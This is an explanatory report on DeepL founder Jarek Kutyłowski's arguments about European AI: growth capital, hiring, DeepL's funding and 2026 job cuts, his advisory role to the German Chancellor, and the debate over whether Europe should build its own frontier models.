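# Jarek Kutyłowski on Europe's place in AI: capital, talent and sovereignty

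## Who Jarek Kutyłowski is and where he has set out his views

Jarek (Jarosław) Kutyłowski is a Polish-born computer scientist and the founder and chief executive of DeepL, an artificial intelligence company in Cologne best known for its online translator. He also takes part in the public debate about whether Europe should build AI itself or buy it from the United States and China, and why so few European AI companies grow large. DeepL trains its own models in Europe, competes with Google and OpenAI, and has investors on both sides of the Atlantic, so Kutyłowski has first-hand experience of these problems and a stake in how governments respond to them.

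### Career and company

Wilks (2026) reported for Euronews, in *Why learn German when AI can talk for you, asks DeepL CEO*, that Kutyłowski grew up between Poland and Germany. He began programming at ten and later took a doctorate in computer science with an emphasis on mathematics, according to re:publica's *DeepL Dive* (2025), a speaker page for the Berlin conference on digital society. He told the venture capital firm Atomico (2025) that his Polish university was very theoretical, and that there were few founders to imitate there or in Paderborn, the small German city where he did his doctorate. He told the podcaster Seb Johnson, in *Why DeepL wouldn't settle for "good enough" AI* (2025), that he speaks three languages but is more of a technologist than a language person.

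Before DeepL he was chief technical officer of Linguee, a multilingual dictionary company that used computer analysis of bilingual texts on the web, according to O'Brien (2023) in *'2023 was a tough year'*. DeepL grew out of Linguee, though accounts of the founding differ a little. According to the company's own material, Kutyłowski founded it in 2017, while Wilks calls him a co-founder. *"A grounded visionary". DeepL founder Jaroslaw Kutylowski*, a profile on Porta Polonica, a website about Polish life in Germany, reports that he spent years as technical chief and became chief executive only in 2019. It also dates the launch to 2016, whereas Kutyłowski says 2017. The Linguee connection matters more to his argument than the dates do, because DeepL began inside a business that already worked with translated text, a start that most founders do not have.

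DeepL's opportunity came from neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that people write. Kutyłowski told both Atomico and Johnson that the big technology companies would have to throw away their existing translation systems and start again, which put a newcomer on roughly equal terms. He described the training in a German television interview, Börse im Ersten's *Jaroslaw Kutylowski (DeepL) im Interview über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2025). A model starts out unable to translate. It then works through a very large number of translated documents, along with untranslated text in the target language, and gets slightly better with each one. Human translators provide the final improvement by teaching it what a good translation looks like.

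By 2025 DeepL had moved its service to large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. It built the models itself and trained them only to translate and to improve writing. It does this work in a data centre in Sweden. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) note in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* that DeepL relies on acquiring high-quality data instead of trying to match Google's volume.

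DeepL translates short texts for free and earns its income from subscriptions, above all from businesses. Typical customers are law firms, banks, governments and manufacturers with technical manuals. Lewin (2024) names Deutsche Bahn, Nikkei, Zendesk and Coursera as customers in *DeepL founder Jarek Kutyłowski on how to have an edge in AI*. The company was profitable early on. O'Brien found that it made a net profit of €1.5 million in 2021 on revenue of €28.3 million, more than double the previous year's.

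Customer numbers are harder to interpret. O'Brien reported 20,000 paying companies in December 2023, Lewin more than 100,000 businesses and governments seven months later, and DeepL (2025) over 200,000 business customers in November 2025. The fivefold rise in seven months is probably partly due to a change in what the company counts, so these figures are a poor measure of growth. Figures for research staff are also hard to compare. Kutyłowski told the news site Semafor in 2024 that up to 100 of about 1,000 employees worked on research, while Lewin reported that more than 60% of the company was focused on research and development, which presumably includes the engineers who build the product.

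Google Translate has been DeepL's main rival from the start, and many general-purpose chatbots have since become rivals too. Kutyłowski conceded to Johnson that anyone can now get good translations through phones, search engines and chatbot subscriptions. DeepL has responded by concentrating on work where the remaining errors have serious consequences. Unlike someone reading a restaurant menu, a lawyer cares whether a translated contract needs one correction or none.

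Quality alone may not be enough, though, since nearly every business already buys software from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Kutyłowski gave this as the reason for keeping DeepL's models closed when he spoke at re:publica, in *DeepL Dive* (2025). If the company published them, he said, those larger rivals could adopt its research and catch up. In November 2025 DeepL went from thirty-odd languages to more than a hundred, and it now sells live voice translation and an "agent" that carries out office tasks in finance, legal and personnel departments. With the agent, DeepL has moved beyond the protected market of translation into one that the makers of general-purpose AI also want.

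### The terms of the argument

Kutyłowski and his opponents repeatedly use several terms. Growth capital, unlike early start-up funding, means large investments in companies that already have customers and need money to expand. A scale-up is a young company past the start-up stage that is growing fast in staff, sales and markets. DeepL was a scale-up in May 2024, when it raised $300 million.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A specialised model does one kind of task, as DeepL's translation models do. The AI value chain is the set of businesses that together deliver AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. DeepL makes models and applications but depends on other companies for chips, and Kutyłowski said at re:publica that there is no way around the American chip designer Nvidia.

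Digital sovereignty is the ability of a country or region to choose and control the digital technology it depends on. Even people who advise German governments disagree about whether that requires owning the technology. In *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus define it to include the ability of state, business and society to develop key digital technologies themselves, as well as to use them. In *Technologische Souveränität strategisch sichern* (2025), the German expert council Rat für technologische Souveränität defines the related idea of technological sovereignty as being able to guarantee access to key technologies at any time. Under the council's definition, a sufficiently secure supply of American models could count as sovereignty. It would not be enough for Köhler-Geib and colleagues, or for Kutyłowski, who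 wants Europe to have models of its own.

### What he argues, and where

Kutyłowski argues that Europe can develop AI, but that it must be bolder and improve conditions for the companies that do so. Table.Media's *The easiest way would be not to have an AI Act* (2025) states this position in almost the same terms. He told Atomico that boldness means graduates taking the risk of a start-up over a safe corporate job, Europeans showing more pride in what they can do, and more companies working on the underlying technology as well as on products. It also means selling to the whole world from early on; DeepL expanded first to Asia and then to the United States. The conditions he wants to improve include finance, regulation and the technology industry's standing in public life.

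He has made this case mostly in interviews and on conference stages, and the early ones are more about DeepL than Europe. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, published O'Brien's article on 4 December 2023 and Lewin's podcast interview on 1 July 2024. In both he talked about hiring and the pace of competition. He said Europe had plenty of technical talent, and he singled out Polish education for its grounding in fundamentals.

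In 2025 he began to address the public and politicians more directly. On German television on 21 February, two days before a federal election, he said that Germany and Europe need strong AI companies and have too few. That May he gave a conference talk titled "AI Made in Europe: Ready to Lead Globally", which is listed on the speaker page *Dr. Jarek Kutylowski*. He also spoke with the researcher Katharina Meyer at re:publica that month.

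When Meyer asked what he wanted from the ministries, Kutyłowski mainly asked for prestige. He said politicians should give technology companies a more prominent place in a country whose people think of it as industrial. He pointed to France, where Paris has become known as a technology centre, and added that such publicity costs little. He sounded content about money, calling himself a fan of private finance and saying that a company with a good idea, a good team and some proof of both should be able to find investors. He also said that regulation does not stop anyone from building a company in Europe, though it may push companies towards other markets.

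Atomico, which hosted the interview of 25 June 2025, is an investor in DeepL; DeepL (2024) listed it among the existing shareholders taking part in that year's funding round. Its interviewer introduced the series as one about the great founders the firm has the privilege of working with, and the questions were friendly throughout. When Kutyłowski said that the EU's AI Act was making his customers hesitate, for instance, he was not asked for evidence that rules were slowing the market. The interview is therefore a good source for his views but weak evidence that they are right. Much as he did at re:publica, he asked politicians, here presidents and prime ministers, to say publicly that technology will shape their economies and that Europe has to take part.

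Two more interviews followed in November. Table.Media, a German publisher of policy briefings, published one on 6 November under a headline about the AI Act. Johnson recorded the other at Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki, and posted it on 20 November. In Johnson's interview, Kutyłowski gave his fullest account of how being in Europe had helped DeepL. He said that living among many languages helped the company understand its customers' problem, that it faced less competition for staff in its early years than it would have in a big technology hub, and that European buyers recognised it as a European company. He tied the first advantage to translation in particular, and it would do little for a European company that makes, say, coding software.

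By autumn 2026 sovereignty had become his main theme. On 21 September John Reynolds interviewed him on video for Tech.eu's *DeepL boss* (2026) about European sovereignty and the merits of not listing on the stock market; the headline quotes him as saying that being private right now has a "lot of advantages". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports him telling Politico in October that Europe needs its own models and the whole value chain around them. He had already told Atomico that he wanted more European companies to enter the race with the big players abroad. But the whole value chain includes chips, which he had treated at re:publica as something a company buys from Nvidia once it has the money.

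### The Chancellor's strategy group

Kutyłowski also advises the German government directly. On 7 November 2025 DeepL announced that he had joined the Chancellor's Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation (*Strategiekreis für Technologie und Innovation*), which the company described as the Chancellery's highest advisory body in the field. Chancellor Friedrich Merz sits on it with the head of the Chancellery and the ministers for finance, economic affairs, research and digital affairs. Of the eight members from outside the government, four lead or represent research organisations, including the Fraunhofer Society and the national academy of engineering, acatech. The other four come from the machine-tool maker Trumpf, the vaccine company BioNTech, Lufthansa and DeepL.

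The group had held its first meeting the day before the announcement, on the same day as the Table.Media interview. In that interview, Kutyłowski called the AI Act a hindrance. He did not mention the Act in the company's press release, where he said Germany had a strong industrial and scientific base but had difficulty putting AI to use and scaling it up. "It is not too late for Germany to assume a global leadership role," he said, and he welcomed AI becoming a national priority. He described his own role as representing the perspective of the AI industry.

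The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2026), whose director Dietmar Harhoff is also a member of the group, reported a second meeting in March 2026. The group continued with its two topics from November, AI and innovation in defence, and looked at ways to strengthen the German innovation system.

Some members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, asked the government in writing about the group's mandate, membership and working methods, and about its influence on political priorities and funding decisions. Germany's federal government replied in February 2026, and its answer included a list of the permanent members from its own ranks (Bundesregierung, 2026). The question of influence concerns Kutyłowski more than most of the other members, because AI is one of the group's two standing topics and he is the only member who runs an AI company.

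## Growth capital, scaling up and hiring researchers

In his interviews, Kutyłowski has talked much more about hiring and selling abroad than about raising money. In the conversation published as *re:publica 25* (2025), he called financing the most important question at the beginning, because getting hardware depends mainly on being able to pay for it. Martino Cadoni, who joined DeepL as chief financial officer in November 2025, said in DeepL's *Scaling trust in AI* that AI companies need more money for research and computing than other software companies, both at the start and later. He said those that build their own models need the most. Cadoni also wants Europe to produce more "decacorns", start-ups worth over $10 billion.

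These remarks make a good case for growth capital. A company that trains its own models must keep paying for new ones while much richer rivals do the same, so one funding round does not last long. But Kutyłowski did not argue that Europe is short of such money. At re:publica he said that the markets work quite well, and he treated a failure to find investors as a sign that a company is poorly placed. He compared choosing investors to hiring staff, and said that a company in good standing can look for them all over the world. On this view, good European AI companies should find the capital they need, whether or not it comes from Europe.

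Kutyłowski advises companies to sell to the whole world unless they have found a niche in Europe or in a single country, he told Johnson in *Jarek Kutylowski, CEO and founder at DeepL* (2025). Selling abroad takes local knowledge. DeepL can check its German translations in Cologne, he said at re:publica, but it needs people in Japan to talk to customers there and report back on what works. A company also has to produce documentation, sales material and customer support in each new language before it knows whether anyone will buy. According to a profile published with Johnson's interview, Kutyłowski argued on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2026 that AI translation can reduce this upfront investment. DeepL sells AI translation, and language is only one of the barriers to expansion. He has said very little in his interviews about the others, such as the different company law, taxes and employment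 rules of 27 countries.

DeepL's expansion suggests that national borders matter most later, when a company starts selling to large businesses. Anyone with a browser could try the free translator and then subscribe, so DeepL could win customers in countries where it had no office. The United States was already its third-largest market in May 2024, four months after it opened its first American office, according to DeepL (2024). Large businesses expect longer conversations and local sales teams, which makes expanding across borders expensive.

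Kutyłowski also thinks distance weakens the European start-up scene. He told Atomico that Europe has no central hub and that things would be a little easier if everyone lived in one city or around one campus. His interviewer was more positive, praising the spread of start-up clusters into Central and Eastern Europe. Both could be right, since a founder in Cologne may hire more easily but have more trouble meeting other founders.

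### Who paid for DeepL's growth

DeepL raised its first widely reported large funding round in January 2023. O'Brien put the round at €100 million and the company's valuation at $1 billion, which only five private European technology firms reached that year. The Next Web (2024) said the amount was undisclosed and the funding climate was tough. In May 2024 DeepL raised $300 million at a valuation of $2 billion. The company called the round "heavily oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more money than it accepted.

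| Investor | Round | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Atomico | 2023 and 2024 | United Kingdom |
| IVP | 2023 and 2024 | United States |
| Bessemer Venture Partners | 2023 | United States |
| Index Ventures | 2024, as leader | United Kingdom and United States; founded in Switzerland |
| ICONIQ Growth | 2024 | United States |
| Teachers' Venture Growth | 2024 | Canada |
| WiL | 2024 | United States and Japan |

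None of these investors has its head office in the European Union. DeepL also names Benchmark, another American firm, among its backers. At re:publica, Kutyłowski said he felt responsible for investors' money partly because it might come from "our pension system", but some of the money in the 2024 round came from the pension savings of teachers in Ontario.

It is harder to say how much of the money was American, because DeepL has not published what each investor contributed. In such cases the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, divides the round equally among the participants, but it warns that a lead investor may supply 20 to 50% of the total. For Index Ventures, which led the round, that would be between $60 million and $150 million. Whether the round looks mainly American or fairly mixed therefore depends a good deal on how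 one classifies Index. A fund's address also doesn't reliably show whose money it manages, because funds in London and San Francisco raise capital from all over the world.

Still, the investor list fits the view that the EU has too few large growth funds of its own, but it weakens the view that a good AI company in Germany cannot raise a large sum. DeepL is an unusually favourable case, though. The introduction to Sifted's *DeepL founder Jarek Kutylowski on how his AI startup took on Google* described it as a profitable business built with comparatively little venture capital, and investors like companies that have already shown they can do without their money. DeepL's history doesn't show whether a company that needed $300 million before it had any customers could raise it.

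Other European AI companies also raised large sums in the same period. The AI Now Institute listed eleven of them and what they had raised by September 2024. The French model developer Mistral had raised $1,054 million, the German defence company Helsing $824 million and DeepL $500 million. Together, these three had raised about 72% of the eleven companies' total. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, had raised $260 million. The list is only a selection, but it suggests that large investments were available to a few companies and much scarcer for the rest.

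In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that DeepL was talking to advisers about a stock market listing in the United States, possibly in 2026. According to heise online's *DeepL is apparently considering an IPO on the US stock exchange*, Bloomberg's sources thought DeepL could aim for a valuation of up to $5 billion, and the company declined to comment. DeepL's latest valuation was still the $2 billion of 2024 when Tech.eu's *German AI translation startup DeepL to axe 250 staff* (2026) appeared in May 2026.

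In a September 2026 interview with Tech.eu, Kutyłowski argued for staying private, though the text published with the video does not give his reasons. He had not previously described private ownership as a way to avoid pressure, and at re:publica he said that there is always pressure, listed or not. One clear advantage is that a private DeepL does not have to publish revenue figures and other key financial information regularly, as a listed company would. Kutyłowski said in Pulse 2.0's *DeepL* that the company does not share this information. Keeping it private probably mattered more than usual at the time of the Tech.eu interview, four months after DeepL had announced that it would cut a quarter of its jobs.

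A company that stays private has to go back to private funds for its next large sum, and the largest of these funds are mostly American. This drawback of staying private is relevant to his wider argument.

### The European Tech Champions Initiative

European governments have tried to create more large growth funds through the European Tech Champions Initiative. The money takes several steps to reach a company:

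1. Six EU member states and the EIB Group, which consists of the EU's public bank and its investment fund, put money into a fund of funds, which invests in other funds and not directly in companies. It has €3.9 billion.
2. The fund of funds puts this money into privately managed growth funds, especially "mega funds" that aim to raise more than €1 billion each. Their managers raise the rest from other investors.
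3. The managers choose companies that are already growing and buy shares in them.
4. When a growth fund later sells its shares, the fund of funds receives its part of the proceeds and bears its part of any loss.

EIB Group's *European Tech Champions Initiative* lists DeepL as a supported company, along with the Belgian software company Odoo and the German company Cognigy, but does not name the fund that invested in DeepL or the amount. Some public European money still seems to have helped finance DeepL, although every investor in the table above has its head office outside the EU. This need not conflict with Kutyłowski's statement that he is a fan of private finance, because private managers still decide which companies get the money.

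The EIB Group justifies the scheme by pointing to what it calls an annual funding gap of €80 billion. Investors put about €20 billion a year into late-stage venture capital in Europe and about €100 billion in the United States. The initiative's entire €3.9 billion, invested over several years, is less than 5% of one year's gap. A planned second version would raise the sum to €15 billion. These figures cover all kinds of technology companies, so the gap for AI alone could be wider or narrower.

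Calling the difference in investment a "gap" also assumes that Europe could make good use of as much money as the United States, which has a larger economy. Some of the difference may exist because Europe has fewer companies that growth investors want to buy into. DeepL's oversubscribed round, in which investors wanted to put in more than the company would accept, is a small piece of evidence for this. Kutyłowski's emphasis on boldness fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a shortage of money. If too few graduates start ambitious companies, new growth funds will have little to invest in for some years. But founders may be less willing to try if they expect to run out of money halfway. The investment totals cannot separate these two effects.

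European technology companies were still raising money in 2026, with €7.8 billion in February and €7.5 billion in March by Tech.eu's count. British start-ups took the largest share in February, which matters for a programme meant to build up EU companies, because Britain is outside the EU. Tech.eu also found that investors made fewer and larger deals in the first quarter, which favours established companies like DeepL over those still trying to reach that stage.

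### Researchers in Europe, engineers in New York

Kutyłowski is more optimistic about talent than many people who worry about European AI. He argues that Europe educates plenty of capable people and that a company can teach them the rest. He told Lewin that because AI is a young field that changes quickly, he would rather hire smart people who are passionate about learning than people with a lot of experience in it. He told Atomico that European technical staff are often humble and want to build things, which suits a company where everyone has to keep learning.

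In 2023, Kutyłowski told O'Brien that DeepL had doubled its workforce since the January funding round and was recruiting technical staff only in Europe, although it already had a commercial outpost in the United States. It hired many engineers straight from university, and they had to learn quickly. DeepL could therefore staff its research and engineering teams without an American technical office, at least while its models performed a single task.

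He has said less about competition from American laboratories. When Lewin asked how he persuades AI specialists to join DeepL over other employers, he answered that the company is one of Europe's major AI companies and that candidates often know the product already. He did not mention pay or people leaving for American companies in the published highlights. His answer is reasonable for a well-known company, but a new European laboratory without a famous product could not give it.

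DeepL later opened a technology hub in New York. DeepL's *Live from New York!* gives two main reasons for choosing the city. New York has the largest share of Fortune 500 companies, the biggest American companies by revenue, and one of the richest pools of technical talent in the world. DeepL's new chief technology officer, Sebastian Enderlein, headed the hub. He had led engineering at the Munich software company Personio and had earlier worked for Salesforce and Uber. DeepL presented the hub as an addition to its European research staff, not a replacement.

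This move narrows the claim that Europe has plenty of technical talent but does not refute it, because a company that wants American customers has good reason to put engineers near them. Kutyłowski's evidence is mostly about young researchers and engineers. People who have helped a technology company grow from a thousand employees to many thousands are a different group, and more of them have worked for American companies because more American companies have grown that large. Kutyłowski told Atomico that finding and thinking about senior staff took perhaps half of his time, which suggests that such people are hard to find.

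DeepL's experience also cannot show how many researchers Europe loses. The company knows about the people who accepted its offers, and perhaps those who declined, but not about doctoral students who went directly from Zurich or Warsaw to California. Measuring that loss would require following graduates of European universities to their employers over several years. DeepL could hire successfully whether the loss was small or large, since a company of about a thousand people needs only a small fraction of Europe's graduates.

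### "Americanization" and the job cuts

DeepL's search for experienced managers led to criticism in the German press. The business newspaper Handelsblatt investigated the company's finances and working culture as DeepL was reportedly preparing to list its shares in the United States. From mid-2023 the company had brought in senior managers who had worked for American companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce, and had replaced its German finance chief. Former sales employees described constant pressure to produce results for investors and resentment over trips for top performers. Critics called these changes "Americanization", and anonymous reviewers on Kununu, a German website where employees rate their employers, complained that Silicon Valley types were destroying the old culture.

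Kutyłowski replied that new people and new structures are typical of fast-growing start-ups, and that staff turnover was well below the industry average. The company dismissed unfavourable results from internal staff surveys as one-sided. His reply is plausible but incomplete. Unhappy employees are more likely than happy ones to post anonymous reviews, and some older staff in any fast-growing company will miss the way things used to be. But low average turnover across a company doesn't rule out serious trouble in one department, and the complaints came largely from sales.

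The financial reporting is more useful for testing his diagnosis. According to Handelsblatt, DeepL's internal forecast from November 2024 was for revenue to reach almost €338 million by the end of 2026, and the company planned to make operating losses until at least 2027. Particle.news' *DeepL Cuts About 250 Jobs in AI-First Reorganization* reports from company filings that revenue grew from €55.1 million in 2022 to €156 million in 2024. To meet the forecast, DeepL would have had to grow by about 47% a year for two more years. DeepL had made a small profit in 2021, so it had chosen to lose money for several years in order to grow faster. Investors often encourage that choice, but only a company that has found growth capital can make it.

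On 7 May 2026 Kutyłowski announced on LinkedIn that DeepL would cut about 250 jobs, roughly a quarter of the total. He called it the hardest decision of his career, according to heise online's *Cologne AI translator DeepL lays off a quarter of its workforce*. *DeepL* (2026), an entry in the records of Eurofound, an EU agency that monitors working conditions, notes that the cuts would affect the whole organisation. DeepL had just over 1,000 employees before the announcement and more than 900 in May 2024, when it raised the $300 million, so the cuts probably left it smaller than it was then.

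Kutyłowski attributed the layoffs to AI, writing in a post quoted by Tech.eu that it was changing what work exists and how many people it takes to do it well. He said DeepL would move to smaller teams with more freedom to act, and AI would handle the routine work. He would lead a small group to rethink how the company develops products and wins customers. According to Techzine's *DeepL is laying off a quarter of its workforce*, he denied that this was an emergency and argued that a company should restructure before it is forced to.

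This explanation deserves some caution, because DeepL sells an AI agent that does office work, which gives its chief executive a commercial reason to present job cuts as a sign of what AI can do. The explanation may still be true, since AI has made many office and programming tasks quicker. He did not blame the cuts on a lack of capital, European regulation or a shortage of researchers, and a company in California could have published almost the same statement.

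Two other causes probably contributed. The planned losses made staff costs an obvious place to save, especially if revenue was falling behind the forecast, though DeepL has not said whether it was. The market had also become harder. Kutyłowski told Johnson in November 2025 that one of his hardest moments as a founder came when the AI boom filled his market with noise and uncertainty. General-purpose models could by then translate well enough for many users, a problem DeepL would have faced in any country. By mid-September 2026 the company was concentrating more on AI for business customers to compete with large American rivals, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Übersetzen mit eigenem Tonfall* (2026).

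DeepL's next move supports Kutyłowski's complaint about Europe's lack of a central hub more than it supports his other complaints. In June 2026, about a month after announcing the cuts, DeepL expanded into Silicon Valley and took on the team and technology of Mixhalo, a company that transmits live sound with very little delay. *DeepL expands into Silicon Valley, adds Mixhalo team and technology* (2026) presents this as a way to bring voice translation from meetings to large events. DeepL wanted a specialised team with a working product and found one in Silicon Valley, where such teams are most concentrated.

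## Whether Europe needs its own AI models

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from AI. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, called this a major shift, since the message a year earlier had been that European AI was essential to the continent's future independence.

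Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, argued the opposite on 15 October in a LinkedIn essay titled "Build or surrender". Kutyłowski took the same view as Mensch in an interview with Politico. Constantin quotes him as saying that without its own models and the whole value chain, Europe would leave "a large part of the value creation" to others. He gave the example of software engineering, where companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of salaries. Without European models, he said, that money goes to the United States.

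According to Cornelißen's summary in *Mistral-Chef* (2026), Mensch argues that Europe built applications for the internet and left the platforms to others, and that its companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. He expects this dependence to be worse with AI because a model, unlike the internet's open protocols, has an owner who can raise the price, restrict its uses or withdraw a version. He had already told a French parliamentary inquiry in May that the next two years would decide whether Europe keeps a meaningful share of AI's value, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*.

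### The case for building on other people's models

Von der Leyen wants AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving cars. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises initiatives for sectors where "we have the data", including health, transport, advanced manufacturing and defence. In *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“*, Rudl (2026) interprets the speech as a call for AI in every part of society.

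There is a good economic argument behind this. A hospital that uses an American model to plan its operating theatres still keeps the time it saves. Only about 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, according to *造，还是投降？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网. If that is roughly right, Europe could gain a great deal by getting the other 80% to use models that already exist. Money spent on a frontier model, by contrast, may buy something that a competitor overtakes within months. The author Jo Caudron goes further than von der Leyen in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, arguing that Europe should leave the "sprint" for the most powerful model altogether and look for the most useful ones.

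Max Junestrand has had the most success with this approach. He runs Legora, a Stockholm company that makes AI tools for lawyers and buys all its models from American laboratories. In September he told Politico that a European frontier laboratory was wishful thinking and that Europe should put no effort into one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*). He wants Europe to lead the world in applications instead. At a conference in Turin the next month, he called sovereignty in software "kind of an excuse" for companies too timid to compete globally. He said a sovereign product makes no sense to his customers, who have offices in Europe, America and Asia (Constantin, 2026, *Legora's Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*).

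Kutyłowski could agree with much of that, since he also wants boldness and tells companies to sell to the whole world. But he and Junestrand disagree about whether a company can do this for long using a model that somebody else owns.

### A software company's budget

Some invented numbers make Kutyłowski's example easier to judge. A European software company cuts €2 million a year from its engineering payroll, pays an American model provider €1 million, and keeps its output the same. The company is €1 million better off, and €1 million leaves Europe. The engineers are €2 million worse off until they find other work.

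If none of the engineers finds new work, Europe as a whole loses €1 million a year. If they all find equally well-paid jobs, it gains €1 million a year, because it has the same software as before plus whatever the engineers now produce. Europe breaks even if they recover half their lost pay. In general, Europe's gain is *rW* − *F*, where *W* is the payroll saved, *F* is the fee and *r* is the share of lost pay the engineers recover.

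In this example, a European provider charges the same fee for a weaker model that replaces only €1.6 million of payroll. The provider spends half of the fee on American chips and other imports and keeps the rest in Europe.

| Invented figures, € million a year | American model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll saved | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Fee paid | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Company's gain | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Money leaving Europe | 1.0 | 0.5 |
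| Europe's gain if all the engineers find equal work | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Europe's gain if none of them finds work | −1.0 | −0.5 |

With these figures the European model is better for Europe, but the company would still buy the American one, because it has no reason to count the European provider's income. That gives governments a possible reason to intervene, and it is probably the best economic case for Kutyłowski's position. The case is fragile, though, because if the European model replaced only €1.4 million of payroll, Europe's gain with full re-employment would fall to €0.9 million, and the American model would be better for both the company and Europe. The table also overstates the benefit of using the European provider, because it counts everything the provider keeps as a gain, although its staff could have earned money elsewhere.

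The engineers' job prospects matter more here than who owns the model. With the American model, those prospects change the result by €2 million, while the choice of provider never changes it by more than €0.5 million. Kutyłowski is right that money leaves Europe, but Europe still gains if what it buys is worth more than what it pays.

### Who captures the value

Legora's finances complicate Kutyłowski's argument, because investors evidently think that a European company can become very valuable without training a model. *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $550 million in October at a valuation of $8.8 billion, and that its annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million. The valuation is more than four times DeepL's last known one, which dates from 2024.

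Still, Legora's valuation is a forecast, and its recurring revenue isn't profit. Legora pays American laboratories for the models it runs on, so part of every subscription goes abroad, as in Kutyłowski's example. Atreides Management, which led the round, is American too, so some of the gains in Legora's value will also leave Europe. The same is true of DeepL, even though it owns its models, because nearly all its investors are from outside the EU.

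Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the American firm General Catalyst, one of Legora's investors, told the Turin audience that services make up 70% of Europe's economy and that AI is starting to replace some of that work. Unless Europe has its own energy and computing centres, she said, there will be an "involuntary transfer of wealth" to the US and elsewhere. Both are lower in the value chain than Kutyłowski's company. Tech Policy Press' *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* is more pessimistic, arguing that value flows abroad even where Europe builds its own AI, because companies like DeepL end up depending on American cloud providers. If so, a European model alone would keep only part of the money in Europe, and how much would depend on what its maker has to import.

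### Price rises and lost access

In the worked example, the American provider could raise its fee from €1 million to almost €2 million before the company would want its engineers back. It could charge even more if the engineers had left for good and were hard to replace. Competition should normally prevent this, since the company can threaten to switch to another American laboratory.

Competition between laboratories offers less protection against a government, because an American government that restricts one laboratory could restrict the others as well. On 12 June 2026 Europeans lost access to the newest models of the American laboratory Anthropic. Caudron writes that Washington cut them off, while 虎嗅网 describes an 18-day suspension by Anthropic itself, which it links to the US government's security concerns. Either way, as Mensch stresses, nobody in Europe made the decision. A law firm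 can probably manage with an older model for 18 days, but the loss would be more serious for a hospital that had reorganised its work around the new one.

Over the past year, European customers have waited longer than Americans for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because American companies and cybersecurity authorities got them first. When Politico asked Junestrand whether this was a competitive disadvantage, he said that of course it was. This is a significant concession, because his company's product can only be as current as the models it receives. Stanciuc also points out that Junestrand has a commercial interest, since money Europe doesn't spend on a laboratory could go to companies like his.

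Some Europeans would bargain for access to frontier models. Europe 2031, a widely discussed scenario published in June, depicts Europe declining after it falls behind in AI. Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects that the scenario would have Europe offer almost anything for these models, including energy and permitting incentives for the big American cloud companies. The objection has some force, because a country that has given away its bargaining power to get a model has little left when the supplier changes the terms.

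Open models are another option. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so that customers can run it on their own machines. According to 虎嗅网, one of Mistral's customers recently replaced Mistral's models with the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on servers in Europe, and halved its costs. Mensch answers that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence", because others decide what comes next and under which licence. That is true of future versions, but nobody in China can switch off a copy already running on European servers. An open model therefore protects quite well against a sudden cut-off, but less well against falling behind over several years.

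### Whether Europe can afford the frontier

According to 虎嗅网, people who want Europe to stop developing frontier models argue that one generation costs hundreds of millions of euros and that the next will cost billions. Mistral is the main evidence that Europe can make the attempt. Investors valued it at €21 billion in September, and it plans to raise more capital and increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. Its American rivals are also expanding, from a much larger base, so this growth would not necessarily mean that Mistral is catching up.

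Mistral presented Large 4 on 6 October and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, as Cornelißen notes. The launch shows that a European company can keep producing new models, but not that they are as good as the best American ones.

Elsewhere in Europe, the work is split among national projects. In *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, Kostanic (2026) interviewed the Polish computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, who says national silos are holding the continent back. Merging the 35 projects would reduce duplication, but their combined budget may still be too small.

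How good a European model has to be depends on what it is for. A European laboratory that wants to win customers from OpenAI on quality has to match it almost continuously. The model can be some way behind if its purpose is to keep hospitals and ministries running when America cuts them off, and 虎嗅网 describes Mensch's aim partly in these terms, as a strategic backup. A backup would be cheaper, but somebody still has to pay for it when most customers don't choose it in normal times.

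A laboratory also keeps expertise in Europe. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to sustain its advantages in applied AI, but doesn't have to win the race to build ever larger models. This seems more convincing than either slogan, because companies that have never trained a model will find it hard to judge the ones they buy, and harder still to train their own if they have to.

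### What "our own models" means coming from DeepL

Kutyłowski's company, DeepL, makes specialised models, and he did not say in the published quotation that Europe needs frontier models. Constantin places him beside Mensch in a dispute about frontier models, which fits his conclusion better than it fits DeepL's work. His software example adds to the confusion, because programmers mostly pay for general-purpose models from the big laboratories, and DeepL doesn't sell a substitute.

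The cost objection is much weaker if "our own models" means specialised ones. DeepL has competed with Google on a single task with far less money than Mistral has raised. Kaltheuner and Saari treat DeepL as the obvious counterexample to application companies like Lovable, a Swedish firm whose customers describe software in ordinary language and have AI write it. Other German companies are looking for similarly narrow fields. Bernhard Rohleder, head of the industry association Bitkom, told the German broadcaster DW that many are building their own AI, including foundation models for data from machines and tables. American laboratories have no head start with a factory's sensor readings, because those are not on the public internet.

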